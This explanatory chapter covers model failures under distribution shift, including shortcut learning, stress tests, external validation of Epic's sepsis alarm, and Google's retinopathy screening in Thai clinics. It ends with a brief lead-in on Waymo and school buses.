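In some datasets, models with better held-out scores even perform worse elsewhere. This happens when a shortcut raises the score. Suppose a bird's shape identifies it correctly in 90% of photographs anywhere, while the background does so in 95% of the development photographs but only 5% of those in use. A model that relies on the background scores five points higher on the held-out test, then is wrong on 95% of photographs in use. With underspecification, choosing a model by held-out score leaves its performance elsewhere to chance, but here it reliably picks the worse model.

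Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where accuracy on new data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they added a method that forces models to use different features. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

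Teney and colleagues think earlier researchers missed this because of how they chose their models. Most researchers train every model to the end and keep the ones with the best held-out scores, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only their own fully trained models and plotted all ten networks on one chart, the inverse pattern disappeared.

This is a good objection to the advice to focus on held-out accuracy, but it doesn't show that inverse patterns are common. The ordinary models on Camelyon17 differed very little in held-out accuracy, and the clearest evidence comes from models trained to be unusual. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse patterns occur.

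*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the test and accuracy outside it negative. A vehicle-detection experiment in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) varied the strength of a shortcut, the link between a vehicle's colour and its type. Strengthening this link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised the score for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and lowered it by 21% on images without it.

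Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift separates the two groups. Under a mild shift, most useful features remain useful, so the better models stay better. Under a larger one, some features become misleading, and a higher held-out score either no longer predicts better performance in the new setting or predicts worse performance. Under an extreme shift, nothing works. They call this ordering informal, and the noise experiment suggests that it is incomplete. A better predictor is probably whether the shift changes features that the competing models rely on to different degrees. Developers seldom know this in advance, but they can check whether the held-out ranking holds by scoring several models, including some from earlier in training, on labelled cases from the new setting. The phone-location study in the mine did something similar and found that the held-out ranking was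 misleading.

### Whether broader training data removes the problem

Broad data are the obvious remedy for underspecification. One case with $x_1 \neq x_2$ was enough to settle the small example, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has seen birds in streets and leaves on plants as well as the usual combinations. If such variety is enough, underspecification is a problem only for small datasets, and models trained on broad data should not repeat the failures of 2020.

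There is a good deal of evidence that training data affects how well a model does in new settings. In the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and about five times as accurate on images with altered contrast. BiT is also a larger network, so its training data may not explain the whole difference. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. On the wildlife photographs, the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data also differed from that of models trained from scratch, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more angles.

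More data from the same source can help too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue, and compares ordinary training with training on grey versions of the images. With 500 training images, the model trained in colour was 13 percentage points less accurate than the one trained in grey when the link between colour and digit changed. With 2,000 images, the gap was 3 points. Larger samples probably help because they contain more images in which colour points to the wrong digit, and the model can learn from these not to rely on colour.

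Teney and colleagues doubt that scale alone is enough. If most pictures of cows show grass, collecting ten times as many in the same way will still give mostly cows on grass. Cows in other places will appear but remain rare, so a model can score well while getting them wrong. Teney and colleagues cite research on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, which found that its robustness came from the mix of its training data, not the quantity. The disagreement is largely about whether exceptions are common enough to affect what the model learns. In CoinRun, a 2% share of exceptions was more than enough, while the maze needed a much larger share.

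Developers can also lose some of a broad model's benefit when they adapt it to a narrow task. Miller and colleagues used ImageNet models to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, and the gap in accuracy between the old and new test sets was smaller than usual. After training on CIFAR-10, similar models were more accurate, but their results on the two test sets followed the usual relationship.

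Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied two recent language models that write and judge computer code. They built predictors that use a model's internal activity or its stated confidence to estimate whether its verdict on a program is right. For one model, the best predictor kept most of its advantage over simple confidence when the programming language changed. For the other, no method stood out, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably from one set of programming problems to another, despite the underlying model's broad training. These results do not measure how well the models write code, but developers may want such predictors to decide which programs need further testing.

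Large general models still make shortcut errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures on cases where a misleading association suggests the wrong answer, and the best model got 37.9% right. The benchmark concentrates on such cases, so this score does not measure accuracy on ordinary pictures. The results are for models available in mid-2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

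Developers can also collect unlabelled cases from the new setting and adjust the model to them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods for doing this on three shortcut benchmarks when such cases were scarce. Most gave limited improvement, and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of these methods are designed to make the old and new inputs statistically similar, which can align the backgrounds instead of the objects. The paper's own method beat ordinary training by 38.9% on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but only by 6.6% on coloured digits.

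Broad training data has made many old failures much less severe, and a 2020 result for a small image classifier does not reliably predict how a current model will behave. But results from 2025 and 2026 contradict the claim that broad data removes the problem.

### What stress tests can and cannot find

A stress test can reveal differences between models that score the same on a held-out set. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build one. Developers can divide the existing test cases into groups and score the model on each group, as with the skin types. They can collect or create cases that differ in a chosen way, such as pixelated images or photographs from another camera. They can also change one detail that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence about a doctor, and check whether the output changes.

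The result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If developers retrain it with a new seed, the new version may behave differently, so they have to run the test again. Dividing existing cases into groups is useful only if every group is large enough. The skin-disease test set had 109 images of one skin type, too few to reliably estimate how much the copies differed.

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues tested their hundred BERT models on whether one sentence follows from another, using stress tests that added spelling mistakes, negations or misleading word overlap, among other variations. Models that did well on one test were often no better than average on another, unless the two tests measured nearly the same thing. A general "robustness" score can therefore hide the weakness that matters for a particular use.

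The most serious limit is that somebody has to think of the shift before testing for it. Moving the coin is an obvious test for someone who suspects that its position matters, but a tester who did not could have generated thousands of new levels with the coin at the end of every one. Anticipating the shift is even harder for chat assistants, because their users can type anything.

Developers can automate some of the search. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for using the same features. If the models agree on the held-out set but disagree on new cases, more than one rule fits the development data, and developers can discover this without guessing the rules beforehand. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the image. The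 method might reveal a problem like CoinRun's, where ordinary retraining always produced the same rule. It doesn't show which model is right, so developers still need labelled cases from the new setting or someone who understands the task.

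## The Epic sepsis alarm checked at another hospital

Hospitals already hold labelled cases from their own setting, because their records show what later happened to each patient. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan used such records to check a sepsis alarm already in use at hundreds of American hospitals.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which inflammation damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early, but the first symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it is hard to know whether antibiotics at home will be enough for a patient who arrives with an infection.

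### What the model predicted

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it added the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that multiplies each input from a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and an alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested setting the threshold between 5 and 8.

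Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* attributes this account to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Its inputs also included antibiotics.

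Researchers had published many sepsis models before this one, but few hospitals had adopted them. Epic's model was already part of the software that staff used all day, and federal rules on such tools were loose. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan's health system had licensed the model, but Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning there, found no independent test of it.

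### The check at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The validation was external because Michigan Medicine was not one of Epic's three health systems. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers counted a hospital stay as sepsis if it met either of two definitions. One was the criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track sepsis. The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, along with two signs of widespread inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all appearing within six hours of one another. By these definitions, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

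The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. If $S_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen stay with sepsis and $S_-$ that of one without,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_+=S_-).$$

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and its earlier work with other health systems, but 0.63 at Michigan.

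The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets its alarm, but the number of alarms does. Michigan used a threshold of 6. For every 1,000 stays, the results come to roughly this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model detected 22 of the 66 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alarm in 775 of the 934 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Only 22 of the 181 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. If staff had evaluated a patient every time the score was above the threshold, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

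Clinicians were already treating many of the patients the model flagged. Wong and colleagues counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients whose antibiotics were late or never came, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. These were 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients clinicians had missed, as some press reports said. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also failed to get timely antibiotics, so it flagged roughly a fifth of the sepsis patients who went without them, the group that most needed an alarm. The model raised 38 alarms for each patient it flagged in this group.

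### Why the result was lower than Epic's

Patients with sepsis may have been harder to tell apart from other patients at Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. A later comparison at four health systems used one definition of sepsis and found AUCs for the same model from 0.65 to 0.84. The model's AUC can therefore differ between sites by as much as Michigan's figure differs from Epic's. But some of that difference may come from how each hospital orders tests rather than from its patients.

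The definition of sepsis had also changed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but he considered billing codes too imprecise, partly because hospitals and departments bill differently. The choice of definition can affect how well a model appears to perform. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one set of predictions from a newer version of the model against three common definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They also cite an earlier study that used diagnosis codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model.

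Another problem is that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and the order goes into the record. A model that raises its score in response may be accurate, but the score adds nothing to what the doctor already knows. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

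Researchers can hide this by counting alarms that came after treatment had begun, which credits the model for patients whom staff had already recognised. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using data from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They kept the patients, the model and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only the point at which they stopped counting predictions.

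| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Removing only the predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. This fits the explanation that the model relied on doctors' suspicion, because doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

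Part of the fall is less damaging to Epic's model, because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the drop for Epic's model may therefore have been unrelated to the orders.

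The scoring method may also help explain why the AUC was slightly worse than chance. The researchers gave each stay the highest score it reached before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to get a high score.

Kamran and colleagues provide the best evidence for any of the four causes, because they changed only one thing at a time. Their results show that late predictions made the model look much more useful than it was. Those results don't explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures, since Wong and colleagues changed both the patients and the definition of sepsis. Both changes probably contributed, and applying Epic's billing-code definition to the Michigan stays would help separate their effects.

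### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and skipped the tuning that every hospital needs to do before using the model. It said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for attending doctors and nurses. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

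Michigan's operations committee had chosen the threshold from within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. Changing the threshold could not have changed the AUC, and other tuning could have done little to improve it, because the original model's weights were the same at every hospital.

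The argument about the 183 patients is stronger. Flagging five extra patients per 1,000 stays would be a real benefit for a disease this dangerous, if the alarms came early enough and staff acted on them. The study could not show whether either would have happened.

Epic also pointed to Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of about 11,500 patients linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues say that before-and-after study has a high potential for bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody received better care.

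Michigan's definition of sepsis is also open to a fair objection, although Epic's reply did not rest on it. The CDC criteria depend partly on blood cultures and antibiotics, so they can miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, who are the patients an alarm should help most. Clinical definitions can also date sepsis too late, so an alarm could come before the official onset and still not be early enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended antibiotics on average 7 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition.

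Later tests of the original model gave mixed results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. But Dutta and colleagues cite a study of another emergency department, which used the Sepsis-3 definition and found an AUC of 0.77, higher than the 0.63 found at Michigan.

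### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version.

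| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four sites. Its AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This is good evidence that the revision reduced the most serious fault in the original. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local training, because every site had trained its own copy.

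False alarms are still a problem. At the threshold in the table, Michigan would get about 190 alarms per 1,000 visits, of which about 25 would be correct. The old model produced 181, of which 22 were correct, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

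The comparison with the old version may also make the new one look slightly better than it is. Staff saw alarms from the new model while the old one ran in the background. If an alarm prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm would then count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

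### What a silent trial can and cannot reveal

A silent trial avoids this problem. The model scores current patients and stores the scores, but clinicians don't see them, so the scores cannot affect anyone's care. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alarms.

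Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States, before the hospitals decided whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. It then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, across 198,494 visits.

The AUC for sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but 21% of all visits reached that threshold and only 11% of those involved sepsis. Limiting the test to predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but limiting it to predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that performance was not significantly worse before clinicians recognised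 sepsis.

Because these hospitals trained the model on their own earlier patients, the trial is closer to an in-distribution test than the Michigan study was. It is evidence that Epic's method of local training can work at another health system, but not that a copy trained in Boston would work in Ohio.

A silent trial uses the data that are actually available when the model makes its prediction, so it can reveal missing inputs, results that reach the record too late, and thresholds that would produce too many alarms. A study of old records can miss these problems if someone has since corrected the records or filled in the gaps. In a silent trial, doctors' suspicions still affect the inputs, because doctors order tests and treatment as usual. Researchers still need to separate predictions made before those orders from predictions made after them.

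A silent trial also cannot show whether nurses would trust the alarm, whether doctors would treat patients sooner, or whether fewer patients would die. Hospitals need a trial with visible alarms for that, preferably one that assigns the alarms at random. Conditions can also change after a silent trial ends, and one run in 2019 could not have measured the effects of COVID-19. Michigan paused its alarms in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alarms can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

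### What another hospital could infer

The model's AUC at one hospital may not carry over to another. It was 0.63 at Michigan, but published results for the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The share of correct alarms is even less likely to carry over. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as at Michigan, but at a hospital where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, it would catch about 7 of the 22 cases per 1,000 patients and raise 166 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms would be right, compared with 12% at Michigan.

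The reason the alarm failed at Michigan is more likely to apply to other hospitals than its score is. Every hospital with the original model had the same weights, including those for antibiotics, and doctors everywhere order tests when they suspect sepsis. So other hospitals had good reason to think that some of their apparently successful alarms were also late. The number would depend on how quickly their staff recognised sepsis and placed orders. A large referral hospital with many very sick patients had more reason to expect a result like Michigan's than a small community hospital did.

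Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called for external validation before hospitals adopt such models widely in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the Michigan study. They worried that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models. The second version is more complex, but hospitals have been able to test it because the test requires only the scores and the patients' records. Researchers can find out whether a score came before the doctor's first order without understanding how the model calculated it.

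Good results for the second version are no reason to trust the first, which more than 100 health care organisations still used in August 2025. Each organisation could compare its stored scores with the times of its own orders and count how many alarms had given its doctors new information.

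## An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

Hospital records were enough to test the sepsis alarm. When Google tried out an AI system for detecting eye disease in Thailand, its researchers also watched nurses use it in the clinics. Many of the problems they saw would not have appeared in the records.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. To screen for it, a nurse photographs each retina with a fundus camera, and someone examines the photographs for damage. Thailand has a shortage of eye specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses there usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several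 weeks, and the results took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message but usually still waited days for an answer.

### Accuracy on stored photographs

Google's system is a deep neural network that reads the photograph itself. Early studies of such networks found sensitivity and specificity above 90% for referable disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy. On stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, Google's network also did better than human graders, with a false negative rate 23 percentage points lower and a false positive rate 2 points higher.

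These were better grounds for confidence than Epic had for its sepsis model at Michigan, because the test photographs came from the country and programme where nurses would use the system. But a test on stored photographs leaves out cases where a nurse couldn't take one. Researchers also commonly exclude photographs too poor to grade, because there is no reliable answer to score the model against.

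### One visit, step by step

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the Google team studied what happened before and after the model read a photograph. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study measured the system's accuracy at the same time, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

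This account combines the experiences of several nurses and patients. A woman with diabetes arrives early, perhaps at 6 a.m., and waits. The nurse seats her at the fundus camera. A good photograph needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but the lighting varies between clinics and is often unsuitable. The nurse also has dozens of patients to photograph each hour. Some pictures come out blurred or with dark areas.

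The nurse then has to send the photographs over the internet to Google's system. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the connection sometimes failed. With one photograph per eye, uploading took two to three minutes per patient. A nurse who sees 24 patients an hour has two and a half minutes for each, so the uploads alone could take all of that time. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

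If the photograph is clear enough, the patient gets a result during the visit instead of weeks later, and the nurse can refer her immediately if she needs treatment. If the system rejects the photograph as too poor, it gives no result. MIT Technology Review reported that this happened to more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%, which suggests that conditions varied widely.

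When the system rejected a photograph, the nurse could retake it or try to edit it while other patients waited. Otherwise the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was a serious burden for someone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. It also frustrated nurses who had seen no sign of disease in the photograph.

Previously, an ophthalmologist looked at the photograph before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The new system could therefore be worse than the slow one it replaced for a patient whose photograph came out badly.

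### The cost of refusing to answer

Google had a good reason to make the system refuse poor photographs. A blur or a dark area can hide the damage that the model is meant to detect, and a patient wrongly told she has no disease could lose her sight. But refusals make a system's measured accuracy look better than the service its patients receive.

Let $r$ be the share of photographs the system refuses and $a$ its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy study that leaves out the refused photographs reports $a$, while the share of all photographs that get a correct answer is

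$$(1-r)\,a.$$

With $a=95\%$ and $r=20\%$, only 76% of photographs get a correct answer.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 photographs are poor, and that the model would be right on 75% of these. If it answers every time, it is right on 760 of the 800 clear photographs and 150 of the 200 poor ones, an accuracy of 91%. If it refuses the poor ones, its measured accuracy rises to 95%, although it is no better at reading photographs. The refusals prevent 50 wrong answers but also withhold 150 correct ones.

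Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each outcome does. If $q$ is the chance that an answer would be wrong, $C$ the harm from a wrong answer and $c$ the harm from sending the patient elsewhere, the system should refuse when

$$qC > c.$$

With $q=25\%$, refusing is right if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as the extra trip. Losing one's sight is far worse than losing a day's wages, so many refusals are probably justified. But $c$ is higher for a farm worker without a car than for someone who lives beside the hospital. Some patients may never make the second trip, and a refusal doesn't protect them. Developers can estimate $q$ from a collection of photographs, but they can't estimate $c$ that way.

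The strict quality threshold therefore protected the model's measured accuracy, because the system rejected photos it might have misread. These rejections meant extra trips for patients and extra work for nurses. An accuracy study would have counted a wrong answer against the model, but not a wasted trip.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the refused photographs together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but she gives no figures. The change restored a step from the old arrangement, in which a specialist looked at the photograph first. It was sensible, but it used more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save, and it did not fix the lighting or the internet connection. For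 later sites, Google began holding design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists.

### Accuracy in the clinics

The accuracy results came out two years later. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image for safety. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference answers. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease.

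| | AI system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Of every 1,000 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system would find about 66 more than the specialists would. This difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), and the specificities are practically the same.

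The model's accuracy therefore largely carried over from stored photographs to working clinics. Any loss can't be measured exactly, because the earlier tests measured referable disease and this study's main results are for more severe disease. The accuracy figures also leave out ungradable images, and the study excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph. The sites referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but this total combines patients with signs of disease, those with poor eyesight and those with ungradable photographs. A clinic planning its workload would need a separate figure for each group.

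This study was published after the one by Beede and colleagues, but its screening dates show that it was under way while they were visiting clinics. The two are therefore best read as accounts of the same deployment, not of a service before and after repairs. This study found that the model read usable photographs at least as well as specialists, while Beede and colleagues found that nurses often could not get a usable photograph or a quick result. These findings are compatible, because better accuracy would have done little for a patient whose photograph the system rejected or who was still waiting because the connection was down.

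In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept that the model performed well but call several of its supposed benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance at follow-up appointments and less work for human graders. They point out that the usual graders in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so a service that combined them with the AI system might produce more false alarms than the study did. Patients who need treatment may also be unable to get it, however accurately the system identifies them. They also say that the slow internet and the problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

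This criticism is fair, because the study measured how well the system identified disease, not how many patients kept their sight. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a study elsewhere in which people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. This result makes the same benefit more plausible in Thailand, but attendance also depends on how far patients have to travel and whether a specialist can see them.

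### From field study to national screening

In a later Thai study, *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, four centres used a different model to rank patients with mild or no retinopathy by their risk of getting worse, then scheduled their next screenings in that order. A good ranking could bring high-risk patients in sooner without adding appointments. However, the study had no comparison group, so it could not directly measure whether patients did better than under ordinary scheduling.

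Google has since licensed its retinopathy model to Perceptra in Thailand and to Forus Health and AuroLab in India. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, the model had by then supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, and the partners aimed to provide 6 million more over ten years at no cost to patients, once local regulators gave approval. That would average 600,000 a year, about as many as the model had supported in total. The number of screenings is weak evidence that the early problems are gone, since it could include visits in which the system refused to grade the photograph.

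Thailand's health ministry is now studying the service as well as the model. *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, a study by the ministry's Department of Medical Services, compares AI screening with screening by health workers. Google says it has also worked with the department on cost-effectiveness. A more sensitive system finds more patients who need treatment, so the health service has to pay for their care as well as the screening.

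By 2026, AI screening for eye disease in Thailand had expanded beyond one company's experiment. The health ministry and the drug company Bayer are promoting AI retinal screening with a target of 4 million people, according to Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา ตั้งเป้า 4 ล้านคน* (2026). Acer Medical (2026) reports that the provincial hospital in Phuket uses the company's VeriSee DR system with its retinal camera. The refusal rate and upload times from the first clinics therefore shouldn't be taken as the performance of current systems.

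### Observation on site and its use for other tools

Google could have learned some of the field study's findings without sending anyone to a clinic. It could have estimated the refusal rate by collecting every photograph the nurses took, including the bad ones, and running the quality check on them. Researchers can also use image collections to test the effect of equipment, as *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* does for the camera. Google could have measured upload times from server logs.

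But no set of images could have shown what people did after a refusal. The researchers saw nurses retaking photographs while the queue grew, and nurses who disagreed with the system but had to send the patient away. They also heard about benefits that an accuracy test would miss. Several nurses said doctors dismissed their readings, and hoped the system's results would back them up. "They don't believe us", one said. Others wanted to improve by comparing their assessments with the system's.

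Interviews can show that a problem exists but measure poorly how often it occurs, and nurses may behave differently when the developer's staff are watching. Eleven clinics in two provinces may not represent the whole country. Observation and interviews work best alongside an accuracy study, as they did here, because observers can explain results that are unclear from the numbers alone.

A different eye-screening tool in the same clinics would be used in the same lighting, by the same busy nurses, for patients who make the same long journeys. It could avoid the upload delays if it ran on a computer in the clinic instead of sending photographs over the internet. It could also reject a very different share of photographs, because each developer sets its own threshold for image quality. Its accuracy would need to be tested separately.

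Poor photographs are a problem outside Thailand as well. MDedge reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs at the primary care sites, while the specialty clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the patients may also have differed, but the result is a good reason to check who will operate the camera before buying such a system.

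Fewer of the findings would apply to a tool for another disease. Perceptra (2026) says more than 630 Thai hospitals use its system to read chest X-rays. Room lighting and pupil size don't affect an X-ray, but a slow connection could still delay the result, and a patient with a suspicious X-ray may still have to travel to see a specialist.

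## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in ten major American cities. In the Thai clinics, Google's own researchers found the problems by watching nurses at work, but much of the evidence about Waymo's failures around school buses comes from outsiders, because school districts had put cameras on their buses.

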